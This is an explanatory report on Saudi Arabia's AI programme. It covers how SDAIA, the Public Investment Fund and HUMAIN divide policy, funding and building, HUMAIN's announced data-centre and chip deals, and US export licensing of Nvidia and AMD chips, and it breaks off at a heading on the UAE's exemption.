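# SDAIA, HUMAIN and the Public Investment Fund: Saudi AI strategy, chip deals and competition with the UAE

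## What SDAIA, PIF and HUMAIN each do

Saudi Arabia runs its artificial intelligence (AI) programme mainly through three state bodies. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a government authority created in 2019, leads policy on data and AI. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the country's sovereign wealth fund, pays for much of the programme. HUMAIN, a company that PIF launched in May 2025, builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops AI models and applications. All three work towards Vision 2030, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's plan to make the economy less dependent on oil.

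Formally, SDAIA writes the rules, PIF supplies the money and HUMAIN builds, but SDAIA's work has overlapped with HUMAIN's. Before HUMAIN existed, SDAIA developed the kingdom's best-known Arabic language model and was arranging to buy chips for such work. It is also building a very large data centre of its own. The arrangement can be read either as a policymaker handing commercial work to a builder or as power over Saudi AI moving from SDAIA to PIF.

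### The 2020 strategy

The programme's founding text is SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020). The National Strategy has six "dimensions", which Saudi officials now usually call pillars: ambition, skills, policies and regulations, investment, research and innovation, and ecosystem. "Ambition" means making the kingdom a global hub for data and AI. "Ecosystem" covers the infrastructure, platforms and partnerships that would get people to use the technology. SDAIA planned to serve national priorities until 2025, build an advantage in a few niches by 2030, and compete as an exporter of AI after that.

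The numerical targets are for 2030. SDAIA wanted about SAR 30 billion of cumulative foreign direct investment in data and AI and about SAR 45 billion of local investment, public and private, for a total of about SAR 75 billion ($20 billion at the riyal's fixed exchange rate). It wanted about 15,000 local specialists in the workforce, another 5,000 "experts" working on innovation, and about 300 start-ups. It also wanted 40% of all workers to have basic data and AI training, and Saudi Arabia to rank in the top ten of an open data index and the top twenty for peer-reviewed publications.

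Progress is hard to judge because later figures measure different things from the 2020 targets. Middle East AI News concluded in *Saudi designates 2026 as Year of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the kingdom had already met many of the goals. Arab News reported in *Saudi Arabia designates 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that more than 11,000 specialists had been trained and that AI companies had received $9.1 billion in funding. But the 2020 target was for working specialists, and those who have been trained may not be working in the field. The $9.1 billion is also less than half of the $20 billion target, even if all of it counts as investment in the sense SDAIA intended.

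The National Strategy barely mentions compute, the computing capacity that AI developers need to train and run models. SDAIA promised to provide "an integral infrastructure" and platforms open to users across the country through partnerships with major companies. It set no target in chips or megawatts of power, and it named no body to build or own the machines, the most expensive part of a national AI programme. These omissions were ordinary for the time, two years before ChatGPT's release. The strategy describes PIF as an "investment powerhouse" with an appetite for technology, but SDAIA gave it no operating role. The investment pillar instead called for targeted funds to draw in local and foreign investors.

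SDAIA was a regulator, promoter and developer of AI well before PIF had an AI company of this size. In 2020, it had three subsidiary bodies. The National Information Center hosted government data, the National Data Management Office wrote data standards and checked compliance, and the National Center for AI was meant to carry out the AI strategy and develop AI products. In a joint press release with IBM (2024), SDAIA described its mandate as regulating and promoting the sector and operating national platforms and infrastructure.

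### HUMAIN's launch and its parts

The Crown Prince announced HUMAIN on 12 May 2025, the day before Donald Trump was due in Riyadh. Soliman (2025) wrote in *Saudi Arabia's AI ambition, and what it means for the United States* that the kingdom had explicitly timed the announcement to the visit. PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) described HUMAIN as a "unified operating company" for the whole chain of AI work, from data centres and cloud services to models and finished products. HUMAIN would also buy hardware and coordinate the kingdom's various data centre projects, a job the National Strategy had not assigned to anyone.

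PIF acts as founder, shareholder and financier. By its own count, it had set up 103 companies since 2017. Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) put the fund at $900 billion and reported that state capital had paid for most of HUMAIN's growth. The amount is less clear, as PIF gave no figure at HUMAIN's launch. In an entry for OECD's *HumAIn* (2026), Saudi Arabia's national contact point reported that PIF was allocating more than $40 billion to AI ventures, including HUMAIN. The French government's economic office in Riyadh, the Service économique de Riyad, credited HUMAIN alone with $100 billion. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither is a record of money spent.

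PIF formed HUMAIN by merging several existing operations, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite*. These included SDAIA's model development team and the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), an investment and development company that PIF had founded in 2021. HUMAIN also took in experts from Aramco Digital, a technology subsidiary of the state oil company, and from Tonomus, which belongs to the NEOM city project. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, had previously run Aramco Digital. The merger took some months to complete, and in October 2025 Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* still described the transfer of SCAI as recent.

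PIF and Aramco (2025) announced that Aramco would take "a significant minority stake" in HUMAIN, but they had signed only a non-binding term sheet and gave no details of the assets involved. On 1 November 2026, they announced that Aramco had acquired 49% through a wholly owned subsidiary and that PIF kept 51% (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). Their joint release, reprinted in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), put Aramco's cash contribution for 2026 at about SAR 9.9 billion ($2.6 billion). Aramco is also contributing AI, computing and digital assets, but the release gave no value for them, so HUMAIN's total value can't be worked out from the cash figure.

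That one payment equals more than a fifth of all the local investment SDAIA had hoped for by 2030. It is still state money, but it moves part of HUMAIN's cost from PIF to the state oil company. Amin has said he wants to list HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, which would bring in private shareholders. Fortune linked the plan to pressure on PIF's companies to rely less on the fund.

### The ALLaM handover

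ALLaM, a family of large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) for Arabic and English, is the clearest case of work passing from SDAIA to HUMAIN. SDAIA's National Center for AI started the project, and SDAIA announced it in 2023, while G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, was also racing to produce an Arabic model. On 21 May 2024, SDAIA and IBM released ALLaM on watsonx, IBM's platform for business customers. Yaser Al-Onaizan appeared at the launch conference as chief executive of the National Center for AI. Microsoft added the model to its Azure cloud that September.

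SDAIA also announced a deal in September 2024 to buy 5,000 Nvidia graphics chips for work on an Arabic language model, subject to US government approval, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. Eight months later, HUMAIN's published remit included buying hardware.

Al-Onaizan also moved to HUMAIN. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia creates future AI powerhouse called Humain* listed the company's first management team, with Al-Onaizan as deputy chief executive and president of data and AI models. The outlet got the list from HUMAIN's own AI assistant, which is an unusual source for personnel news. On 25 August 2025, HUMAIN launched a chatbot called HUMAIN Chat (HUMAIN, 2025). It ran on a new model, ALLaM 34B, which HUMAIN called its flagship. The model has 34 billion parameters, the internal values it learned in training.

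It is unclear how much of ALLaM 34B is HUMAIN's own work. Middle East AI News reported that the model was more than a new version of SDAIA's previous one and that its developers had trained it from scratch. In its launch announcement, HUMAIN wrote that more than 120 specialists had built the model "from the ground up", but also that it builds on models SDAIA's National Center for AI had released earlier.

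A model trained "from scratch" starts with random values instead of an existing model's weights. SDAIA's researchers had explained the difference a year before in *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024), which describes four models. They built three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, from Llama-2, an English-centred model whose weights Meta had published. They added Arabic word fragments to its vocabulary and continued its training on a mix of Arabic and English text. They trained the fourth, which also has 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and then on 1.2 trillion tokens of the mix.

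HUMAIN's two statements can therefore both be true, because a team can start a new model from random values and still reuse the text collection, methods and people of an older project. But SDAIA had already developed a smaller model from scratch, so a stronger claim that appeared in Arab News' *Tech company Humain to launch Allam, first Saudi-developed Arabic AI model* (2025), that HUMAIN's was the first foundational model developed from scratch in Saudi Arabia, is incorrect.

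Not all outsiders have accepted even the weaker version. Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, treated the model as one of SDAIA's that HUMAIN "adopted" and put into a chat service. Nacar cited the 2024 paper for the family's range of sizes, but that paper has no 34-billion-parameter model, so the citation does not establish that this one was SDAIA's. Nacar also could not inspect the model, because HUMAIN offered only the chat interface at the time. HUMAIN Chat launched fifteen weeks after HUMAIN itself, which is little time to plan, train and refine a model of this size. Some of the work probably began while the team still belonged to SDAIA, though no public document confirms it.

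The resulting model was competent but somewhat uneven. Nacar gave it 23 prompts, five times each, and had three other AI models grade the answers. It scored 4.74 out of 5 for formal Arabic. Amin had told the press that it could converse in dialects including Jordanian and Lebanese, but Levantine, the group that includes both, scored lowest of the five dialects tested, at 2.73. With so few prompts, these scores are only a rough indication.

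### What SDAIA keeps

SDAIA lost its model team but kept nearly everything else. It still leads the National Strategy and is the authority behind the 2021 personal data protection law, which the Service économique de Riyad compared to the European Union's data protection regulation. HUMAIN accepts that this law applies to it, and advertised HUMAIN Chat as fully compliant. On AI itself, SDAIA works mostly through guidance. It published ethical principles in 2022, which the Service économique noted are not binding, and has since issued guidelines on generative AI. A more practical risk management framework followed in 2026, which the law firm Gowling WLG called a "hands-on governance tool" in *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*.

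SDAIA also runs computing infrastructure for the government. Its National Information Center operates DEEM, a cloud service for public bodies. *Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper on national control of AI, identifies DEEM as a place where government users could run ALLaM under local control. A national data lake, a shared store of data, connects more than 430 government systems. In January 2026 SDAIA broke ground in Riyadh on Hexagon, a government data centre with a planned capacity of 480 megawatts. Middle East AI News described Hexagon as under construction, which is more accurate than press reports two months later that counted it among the kingdom's completed achievements. At full size, it would have about a sixth of the capacity HUMAIN plans for 2030.

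SDAIA is also responsible for training. More than a million Saudis have taken part in its SAMAI courses, and in February 2026 it signed agreements with 14 universities to teach data and AI in every discipline. It also still represents Saudi AI publicly for the government. When the cabinet designated 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence on 10 March, SDAIA produced the logo and its president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, publicly welcomed the decision.

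The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology has also signed a partnership agreement with HUMAIN, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026), published on 1 September. The two will work together on developing AI infrastructure, look for partners and investment, and commission specialised studies. The terms are loose, but SDAIA might have claimed this subject under the ecosystem pillar. It is also unclear from outside whether SDAIA ranks below the ministry. In the National Strategy, SDAIA wrote that it reported directly to the highest authority in the kingdom, but Oxford Business Group's *Smart moves* placed it under the ministry.

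### Division of labour or shift of power

*Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a survey of public attitudes, presents SDAIA's guidelines as the regulatory foundation and HUMAIN as the "innovation and infrastructure engine" that complements it. Muhammad Khurram Khan, a professor of cybersecurity at King Saud University, gave SDAIA more credit, telling Arab News that it had moved the national agenda from planning to large-scale implementation. There is a reasonable case for seeing SDAIA and HUMAIN as complementary. Until 2025, SDAIA regulated Saudi AI while also developing the country's leading model, which it wanted companies to use. Moving the model to HUMAIN separated the two jobs, as many governments would advise.

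SDAIA still builds infrastructure as well as making policy. It has a government cloud, and a 480-megawatt data centre is on the way. The division seems to be between government systems, which SDAIA operates, and commercial ones, which belong to HUMAIN.

The second reading is supported mostly by how people describe HUMAIN. In August 2025 Arab News wrote that PIF had set up the company to lead the kingdom's AI strategy, which SDAIA describes as its own task. The OECD entry presents HUMAIN as the flagship platform for national AI infrastructure. The transfers also support this reading. Within about a year the model, the team behind it, its chief and the job of buying chips for commercial use had all moved to HUMAIN, which PIF controls. HUMAIN has therefore taken the initiative on commercial models and large-scale compute.

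Mohammed bin Salman chairs PIF and HUMAIN, according to PIF, and the National Strategy names him as chairman of SDAIA. If he still chairs SDAIA, the regulator and the largest company it regulates answer to the same person, who is also prime minister. An SDAIA official who wanted to penalise HUMAIN would then be acting against a company led by their own chairman. This argument is an inference from the official documents, and no named analyst appears to have made it in print. A shared chairman may also help, since he can settle disputes between the bodies quickly.

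There is little evidence of how the relationship between SDAIA and HUMAIN works in practice. SDAIA signs memoranda of understanding with other public bodies, including one on the use of data and AI that the Saudi food and drug regulator, SFDA, has announced. No such agreement between SDAIA and HUMAIN appears to be public, although a whole team moved between them. The Saudi, French and OECD accounts of the two bodies also don't mention any enforcement by SDAIA against HUMAIN. That is weak evidence of leniency, because the company is young and a regulator may settle matters privately. Any test of SDAIA's willingness to act against HUMAIN would probably have to come under the data protection law, because the 2022 ethics principles are not binding.

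## How much of HUMAIN's announced computing capacity exists

### From Project Transcendence to HUMAIN

In November 2024, six months before HUMAIN's launch, Bloomberg reported that Saudi Arabia was planning a single large state-backed AI company called Project Transcendence, in a story carried by The Edge Malaysia (2024). Unnamed people familiar with the plans put the eventual investment at $50 billion to $100 billion. They expected the company to invest in data centres and start-ups, recruit foreign talent and copy the structure of Alat, a manufacturing venture backed by $100 billion from PIF.

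No official body appears to have confirmed the name or the sum, and the government did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. MEED's *Saudi Arabia plans $100bn AI and data entity* (2024) mentions earlier rumours of a Saudi AI fund of up to $40 billion, but nobody announced one at the kingdom's AI summit that September.

The argument that HUMAIN is the successor to Transcendence rests on their similarities. Bloomberg's sources described a national champion at least as big as G42 that might grow out of an AI hub PIF and Google were planning. HUMAIN has much the same remit, and Saudi Compute, an anonymous online tracker, lists the Google hub as launched through HUMAIN. This evidence is circumstantial, and it doesn't show that HUMAIN inherited Transcendence's funding. The $100 billion that the French economic office attributed to HUMAIN may be the Transcendence figure reused.

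### HUMAIN's targets and the doubts about them

HUMAIN states its targets in gigawatts (GW) of power. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. Fortune reported in September 2026 that the company planned 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Two months later, Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gave the 2030 target as 3 GW of data-centre capacity.

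HUMAIN may have raised its target, or only one of the two figures may include power for cooling. Cooling would explain much of the gap but probably not all of it. The National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, wants the data centres it finances to use no more than 1.4 times the power their computers need, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At that ratio, 1.9 GW of computers would need about 2.7 GW in total.

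Optimists argue that customers are already waiting. In August 2025 Amin, HUMAIN's chief executive, said the company had sold all its existing capacity and everything under construction, according to Particle.news' summary *Saudi AI Firm Humain Says Capacity Is Sold Out*. He said only about 1% of customers were in Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told investors that his company's partnership with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had allowed it to "bring that opportunity to Saudi Arabia" (Fortune, 2025). Huang sells the chips and Amin sells the capacity, so neither is a neutral judge of demand.

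The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal calculated that Saudi Arabia has 12 watts of data-centre capacity per inhabitant, compared with about 50 in the UAE and the United States, and called the market "a build-out waiting to be financed". It expects demand from public bodies that must keep data in the country, cloud companies that would rather lease than build, and AI developers looking for cheap power.

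The sceptics mostly accept that there is global demand for more compute, but they doubt that enough customers will sign long contracts for capacity in Saudi Arabia. They also worry about the timing of the funding. Kurt Davis Jr, who also works at Alvarez & Marsal, told Fortune that listing HUMAIN in 2029 would bring in public investors in the middle of construction, with most of its spending still to come. Nexithon Technologies warned that the state could end up paying for idle capacity if customers sign up more slowly than power lines are built.

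### What the deals commit anyone to

A working AI data centre needs a building, a power connection, chips and a customer, and HUMAIN often announces these separately. Adding up the megawatts in its announcements can therefore count the same capacity several times.

In May 2025 Nvidia announced that HUMAIN would build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, with several hundred thousand graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The first batch would be 18,000 GB300 chips. That November HUMAIN (2025) announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years, but some of these were for sites in the United States.

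On the same day, Musk announced that xAI would build a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia with HUMAIN, using Nvidia chips (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia*, 2025). Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reports that the deal was a framework agreement and that the first cluster would have about 18,000 GB300s. Nvidia's first batch for HUMAIN is the same number and type of chip, so the two announcements may well describe the same chips.

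HUMAIN's latest Nvidia plan, from October 2026, is smaller and more specific than its earlier ones. It would add up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs, in two phases. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) put the first phase at 14 megawatts and about 6,000 GPUs of the current Blackwell generation, with deployment starting before the end of 2026. The second would follow in mid-2027, with 70 megawatts and about 21,000 GPUs of the newer Vera Rubin generation, but the whole phase still depends on final agreements. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed US customer. HUMAIN did not make clear whether the 84 megawatts are part of its earlier totals.

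AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, also signed a preliminary deal in May 2025, covering 500 megawatts over five years and up to $10 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026). HUMAIN now has a joint venture with AMD and Cisco, a maker of network equipment, that aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported a further expansion in August. In a news story reposted by LexisNexis, Amin said that a HUMAIN joint venture, apparently this one, would begin with 100 megawatts and that Luma AI, a start-up that makes video-generating models, had contracted to buy all of it. This is the firmest large sale HUMAIN has announced, though it depends on Luma being able to pay.

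Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has two separate projects in Saudi Arabia, only one of which adds to HUMAIN's capacity. That project, with HUMAIN, is for up to 50 megawatts by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). The other is AWS's own cloud region, a group of data centres serving customers in the country. AWS is investing $5.3 billion in it, out of more than $10.3 billion planned for the kingdom, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"أمازون ويب" تستثمر 10.3 مليار دولار في السعودية* (2026). At the end of August AWS said the region was on track to open in December 2026, but no opening appears to have been announced by 5 December.

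PIF's venture with Google Cloud is harder to assess because neither Bloomberg nor the Saudi Compute tracker gives its size in megawatts. Bloomberg's sources expected the two partners to invest $5 billion to $10 billion, and Saudi Compute lists the venture at $10 billion. The tracker also lists Google's ordinary cloud region in Dammam and two of Oracle's, in Riyadh and Jeddah, as open, but these are the cloud companies' own facilities.

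Construction contracts are better evidence than partnerships because they commit money to building. HUMAIN broke ground on its first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, by August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025), HUMAIN CEO Tareq Amin expected both to open in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 megawatts each.

HUMAIN has also hired Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a listed Saudi company, to build data centres. Zawya estimated that one 12-month contract was worth SAR 1.88 billion ($501 million). In 2026 the two companies expanded a 50-megawatt project to 250 megawatts, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*. Work on the additional 200 megawatts had not yet begun. Nexithon Technologies put the expanded contract at more than SAR 8.77 billion ($2.3 billion).

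HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt have started building 100 megawatts of data centre capacity at Oxagon, the industrial part of NEOM on the Red Sea. They expect it to be ready in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Before HUMAIN joined, NEOM and DataVolt had planned to have 1.5 gigawatts running there by 2028, which is now the planned size of the whole campus. Nebius, an AI cloud company, may take half of the first 100 megawatts, but Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* described its agreement as preliminary.

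HUMAIN's largest site is at Al-Saad in east Riyadh, where it wants to develop six 1-gigawatt plots. In spring 2026 it invited contractors to submit proposals for roads, substations and other infrastructure. In October it put a first 100-megawatt data centre out to tender, at an estimated cost of $1 billion with an option to double its size, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). MEED's *Firms prepare bids for 250MW Airtrunk data centre* (2026) reported that contractors were preparing bids in April for a 250-megawatt site that HUMAIN is developing with the Australian company AirTrunk.

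The main deals stood as follows on 5 December 2026. The sizes overlap, so they can't be added up.

| Date | Partner or project | Announced size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported Nov 2024 | Google Cloud and PIF | $5–10 billion | Announced, no capacity given |
| May 2025 | Nvidia | Up to 500 MW over five years | Non-binding |
| May 2025 | AMD | Up to 500 MW over five years | Non-binding, followed by a joint venture |
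| Aug 2025 | First sites, Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 MW each | Construction begun, opening unconfirmed |
| Nov 2025 | Nvidia | Up to 600,000 GPUs, partly in the US | Plan |
| Nov 2025 | xAI | 500 MW | Framework agreement |
| Nov 2025 | Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | 100 MW, up to 1 GW by 2030 | First 100 MW sold to Luma AI |
| 2026 | MIS | 250 MW | Contracted, first 50 MW in progress |
| Apr 2026 | AirTrunk | 250 MW | Contractors preparing bids |
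| Aug 2026 | AWS cloud region | $5.3 billion | Due in December, opening unconfirmed |
| Aug 2026 | AWS and HUMAIN | Up to 50 MW by 2028 | Announced |
| Sept 2026 | DataVolt, Oxagon | 100 MW by 2028 | Under construction |
| Oct 2026 | Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, option for 200 MW | Out to tender |
| Oct 2026 | Nvidia | Up to 84 MW | Planned, 70 MW awaiting final agreements |
| Nov 2026 | Infra loans | GPUs for about 25 MW, grid for up to 1 GW | Financed, amount drawn undisclosed |

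### What is running now

HUMAIN does not appear to have published how much capacity it operates. It must have some, because it runs a public chatbot and Amin spoke of "existing" capacity in 2025. The Riyadh and Dammam sites would provide 200 megawatts if they opened on time and at full size, but there seems to be no public confirmation that either has opened. HUMAIN did not plan to start installing its October order of Blackwell chips until the last quarter of 2026.

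HUMAIN has at most 350 megawatts of buildings finished or in progress across Oxagon, the original MIS project and the first two sites, or 18% of the 1.9 GW target. The rest of the MIS contract would bring the maximum to 550 megawatts, or 29%. The actual totals could be lower because the first two sites may open at less than full size and the MIS project may overlap with one of them.

All data centres in the kingdom, whoever owns them, had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 megawatts in 2021, according to official Saudi data. This includes facilities for ordinary websites and government records as well as AI. SDAIA is adding a 20-megawatt centre north of Riyadh, for which it awarded the contract in July 2025, according to MEED's *Saudi authority awards Salboukh data centre contract* (2025).

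HUMAIN's target is about four times the whole country's capacity at the start of 2026. If the company is starting from close to zero, it must open about 475 megawatts a year from 2027 to 2030. All Saudi operators together added about 400 megawatts in the previous five years. That sevenfold increase makes rapid growth believable, but HUMAIN would have to build several times faster.

### How many GPUs the targets imply

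The October 2026 plan gives a rough way to convert megawatts into chips. Dividing 84 megawatts by 27,000 GPUs gives about 3.1 kilowatts for each GPU, including its share of the processors, network equipment and whatever else HUMAIN counted. At that rate:

- The 1.9 GW target implies about 610,000 GPUs, and a 3 GW target about 960,000.
- The 35,000 chips that the United States has authorised HUMAIN to buy need about 109 megawatts, or 6% of the 1.9 GW target.
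- Nvidia's first batch of 18,000 needs about 56 megawatts.

This assumes that HUMAIN fills all its capacity with GPUs, and that future chips need as much power as the October mix. The two phases of that plan already differ, with about 2.3 kilowatts for each Blackwell GPU and 3.3 for each Vera Rubin GPU. At those rates, 1.9 GW could power between 570,000 and 810,000 GPUs. Newer chips also do more work than older ones, so fewer GPUs would not necessarily mean less computing.

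It's also unclear what counts as one chip in the announcements. Each GB300 module contains two GPUs and a conventional processor. If "35,000 GB300s" means modules, the authorisation covers 70,000 GPUs and about 218 megawatts, twice the figure above. Nvidia's numbers from May 2025 are hard to reconcile with the later plan. At 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, 500 megawatts would run about 160,000 GPUs, far fewer than the "several hundred thousand" announced.

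### Who pays

PIF's pressure on its companies to rely less on the fund is one reason for the listing planned for 2029. Davis called the listing a "funding-discipline decision" as much as a way for PIF to make money. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, which would also help HUMAIN borrow more cheaply. In September 2026 Amin was putting together a team to prepare the listing, but Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reported that HUMAIN had not announced a definite timetable or offering size.

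HUMAIN also wants outside investors to put an initial $2.5 billion into a data-centre fund. The fund would help pay for the 250 MW of capacity that MIS is building, which might later rise to 1 GW, according to unnamed sources in Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026). The sum is close to the reported value of the MIS construction contract, so it would leave little for chips.

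A separate venture fund of at least $10 billion is meant to bring in customers. Amin has said it will invest only in companies that use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or employ people in the kingdom. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates described this to Fortune as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". The fund could fill data centres, but sales to companies HUMAIN has financed are weaker evidence of demand than sales to others.

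The clearest new funding for data centres still comes from the state. In November 2026 HUMAIN signed two loans with Infra totalling up to SAR 2.5 billion ($667 million). One, of up to SAR 1.1 billion, is for GPUs using about 25 megawatts. The other, of up to SAR 1.4 billion, is for substations, power lines and grid connections sized for up to 1 gigawatt of computing. The loans total just over half of the SAR 4.5 billion that Infra and HUMAIN had outlined in a non-binding framework in January. According to Nexithon Technologies, neither side has disclosed the interest rate, the length of the loans or how much HUMAIN has drawn.

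Infra is paying for 1 GW of grid capacity and 25 MW of chip capacity, a ratio of 40 to 1. This makes practical sense because grid connections take a long time to build and chips go out of date quickly. But it means the announced 1 GW is a limit on what HUMAIN could connect in future, and only the 25 MW is computing capacity.

Building 1.9 GW would cost roughly $41 billion before grid connections, based on the combined cost per megawatt implied by the GPU loan (about $11.7 million) and the Al-Saad tender (about $10 million). HUMAIN would pay less if customers such as xAI brought their own chips, and more if the loan covers only part of the price of the GPUs. Alvarez & Marsal estimates the cost for the whole country at up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, if developers deliver about half of the announced capacity.

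Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash, the two Infra loans and the proposed $2.5 billion fund total about $5.8 billion, or 14% of the $41 billion. PIF may have committed much more without publishing the amount. If it hasn't, HUMAIN has to get most of the money from lenders, customers and new shareholders, and will need much of it before the listing planned for 2029.

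## Which chips the United States lets Saudi Arabia buy

The US government requires a licence before anyone ships the best AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, both American companies, to Saudi Arabia. The only authorisation it appears to have announced for HUMAIN covers the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, while the company has talked of deploying up to 600,000 GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the United States. The UAE won a partial exemption from licensing in July 2026, but Saudi Arabia did not.

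### How the licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. Its rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so Nvidia can't avoid the rules by shipping from Taiwan.

The present limits on chips date from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS rates a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for restricted destinations, as do some weaker chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800. Each GPU in a GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, because it can do roughly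 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into Country Groups. The groups that face restrictions on AI chips are D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). Group A:5 contains close partners, which can receive many sensitive goods without a licence.

Saudi Arabia needs licences for AI chips because it has long been in D:4, a list that BIS drew up for missiles. It is also in D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons. Two BIS rules changed the treatment of the Gulf or of remote access in 2026, but neither appears to have changed Saudi Arabia's groups. HUMAIN's need for approval in 2025 is also consistent with the D:4 listing, because by then BIS was enforcing the licence requirement only for the three restrictive groups and for buyers headquartered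 in China or another D:5 country.

Those buyers need a licence wherever they are, so a Chinese cloud company needs one even for Nvidia servers it puts in Riyadh. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that this has been the rule since November 2023.

### From a cap to an authorisation

In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with an exception for 18 allies and partners, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Saudi Arabia was not one of the 18 and would have been in a middle tier of countries, each limited to 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies could have exceeded that limit by qualifying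 as approved data-centre operators.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which removed the cap. It kept enforcing the older requirement for D:4 countries, so Saudi buyers, including the newly launched HUMAIN, still had to wait for permission.

Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025, and the two governments agreed an AI partnership, which was a political agreement and not an export licence. On 19 November the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced separate approvals for HUMAIN and G42 to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the companies share this number, but Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that each would get 35,000.

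At about 60,000 TPP each, 35,000 GPUs come to 2.1 billion TPP. One company thus received permission to buy more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to the whole kingdom over three years.

The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not publish. It said only that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them and would monitor compliance. G42 has a system for this, the Regulated Technology Environment, which Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* described as approved under US guidelines. HUMAIN does not appear to have publicly described an equivalent.

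### What has reached HUMAIN since

HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had received "the full export control approvals" for Nvidia's latest GPUs. But a month after the Washington visit, Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* described talks over the chips and said an export licence was still "forthcoming". Both accounts could be right if the Commerce Department announced its decision before BIS finished the paperwork.

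The delay can't have been long, because Amin announced on 29 December 2025 that the first Nvidia shipment had arrived, though he gave no number, according to the Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). In August 2026 AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN announced that a system using AMD's MI355X chips was live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). HUMAIN therefore has licensed American chips in operation, but it hasn't disclosed how many.

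The AMD chips are also powerful enough to need a licence. They may count towards the 35,000, since the authorisation is for an "equivalent" amount of computing power, or BIS may have licensed them separately without announcing it.

HUMAIN may need a new approval for the second phase of its October 2026 plan to add about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs. The plan seems to fit within the authorisation by chip count, but HUMAIN has already used some of its allowance. The second phase, which has most of the GPUs, would also use Vera Rubin chips, which are considerably more powerful than the GB300. No new approval had been announced by 5 December 2026.

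### The UAE's exemption

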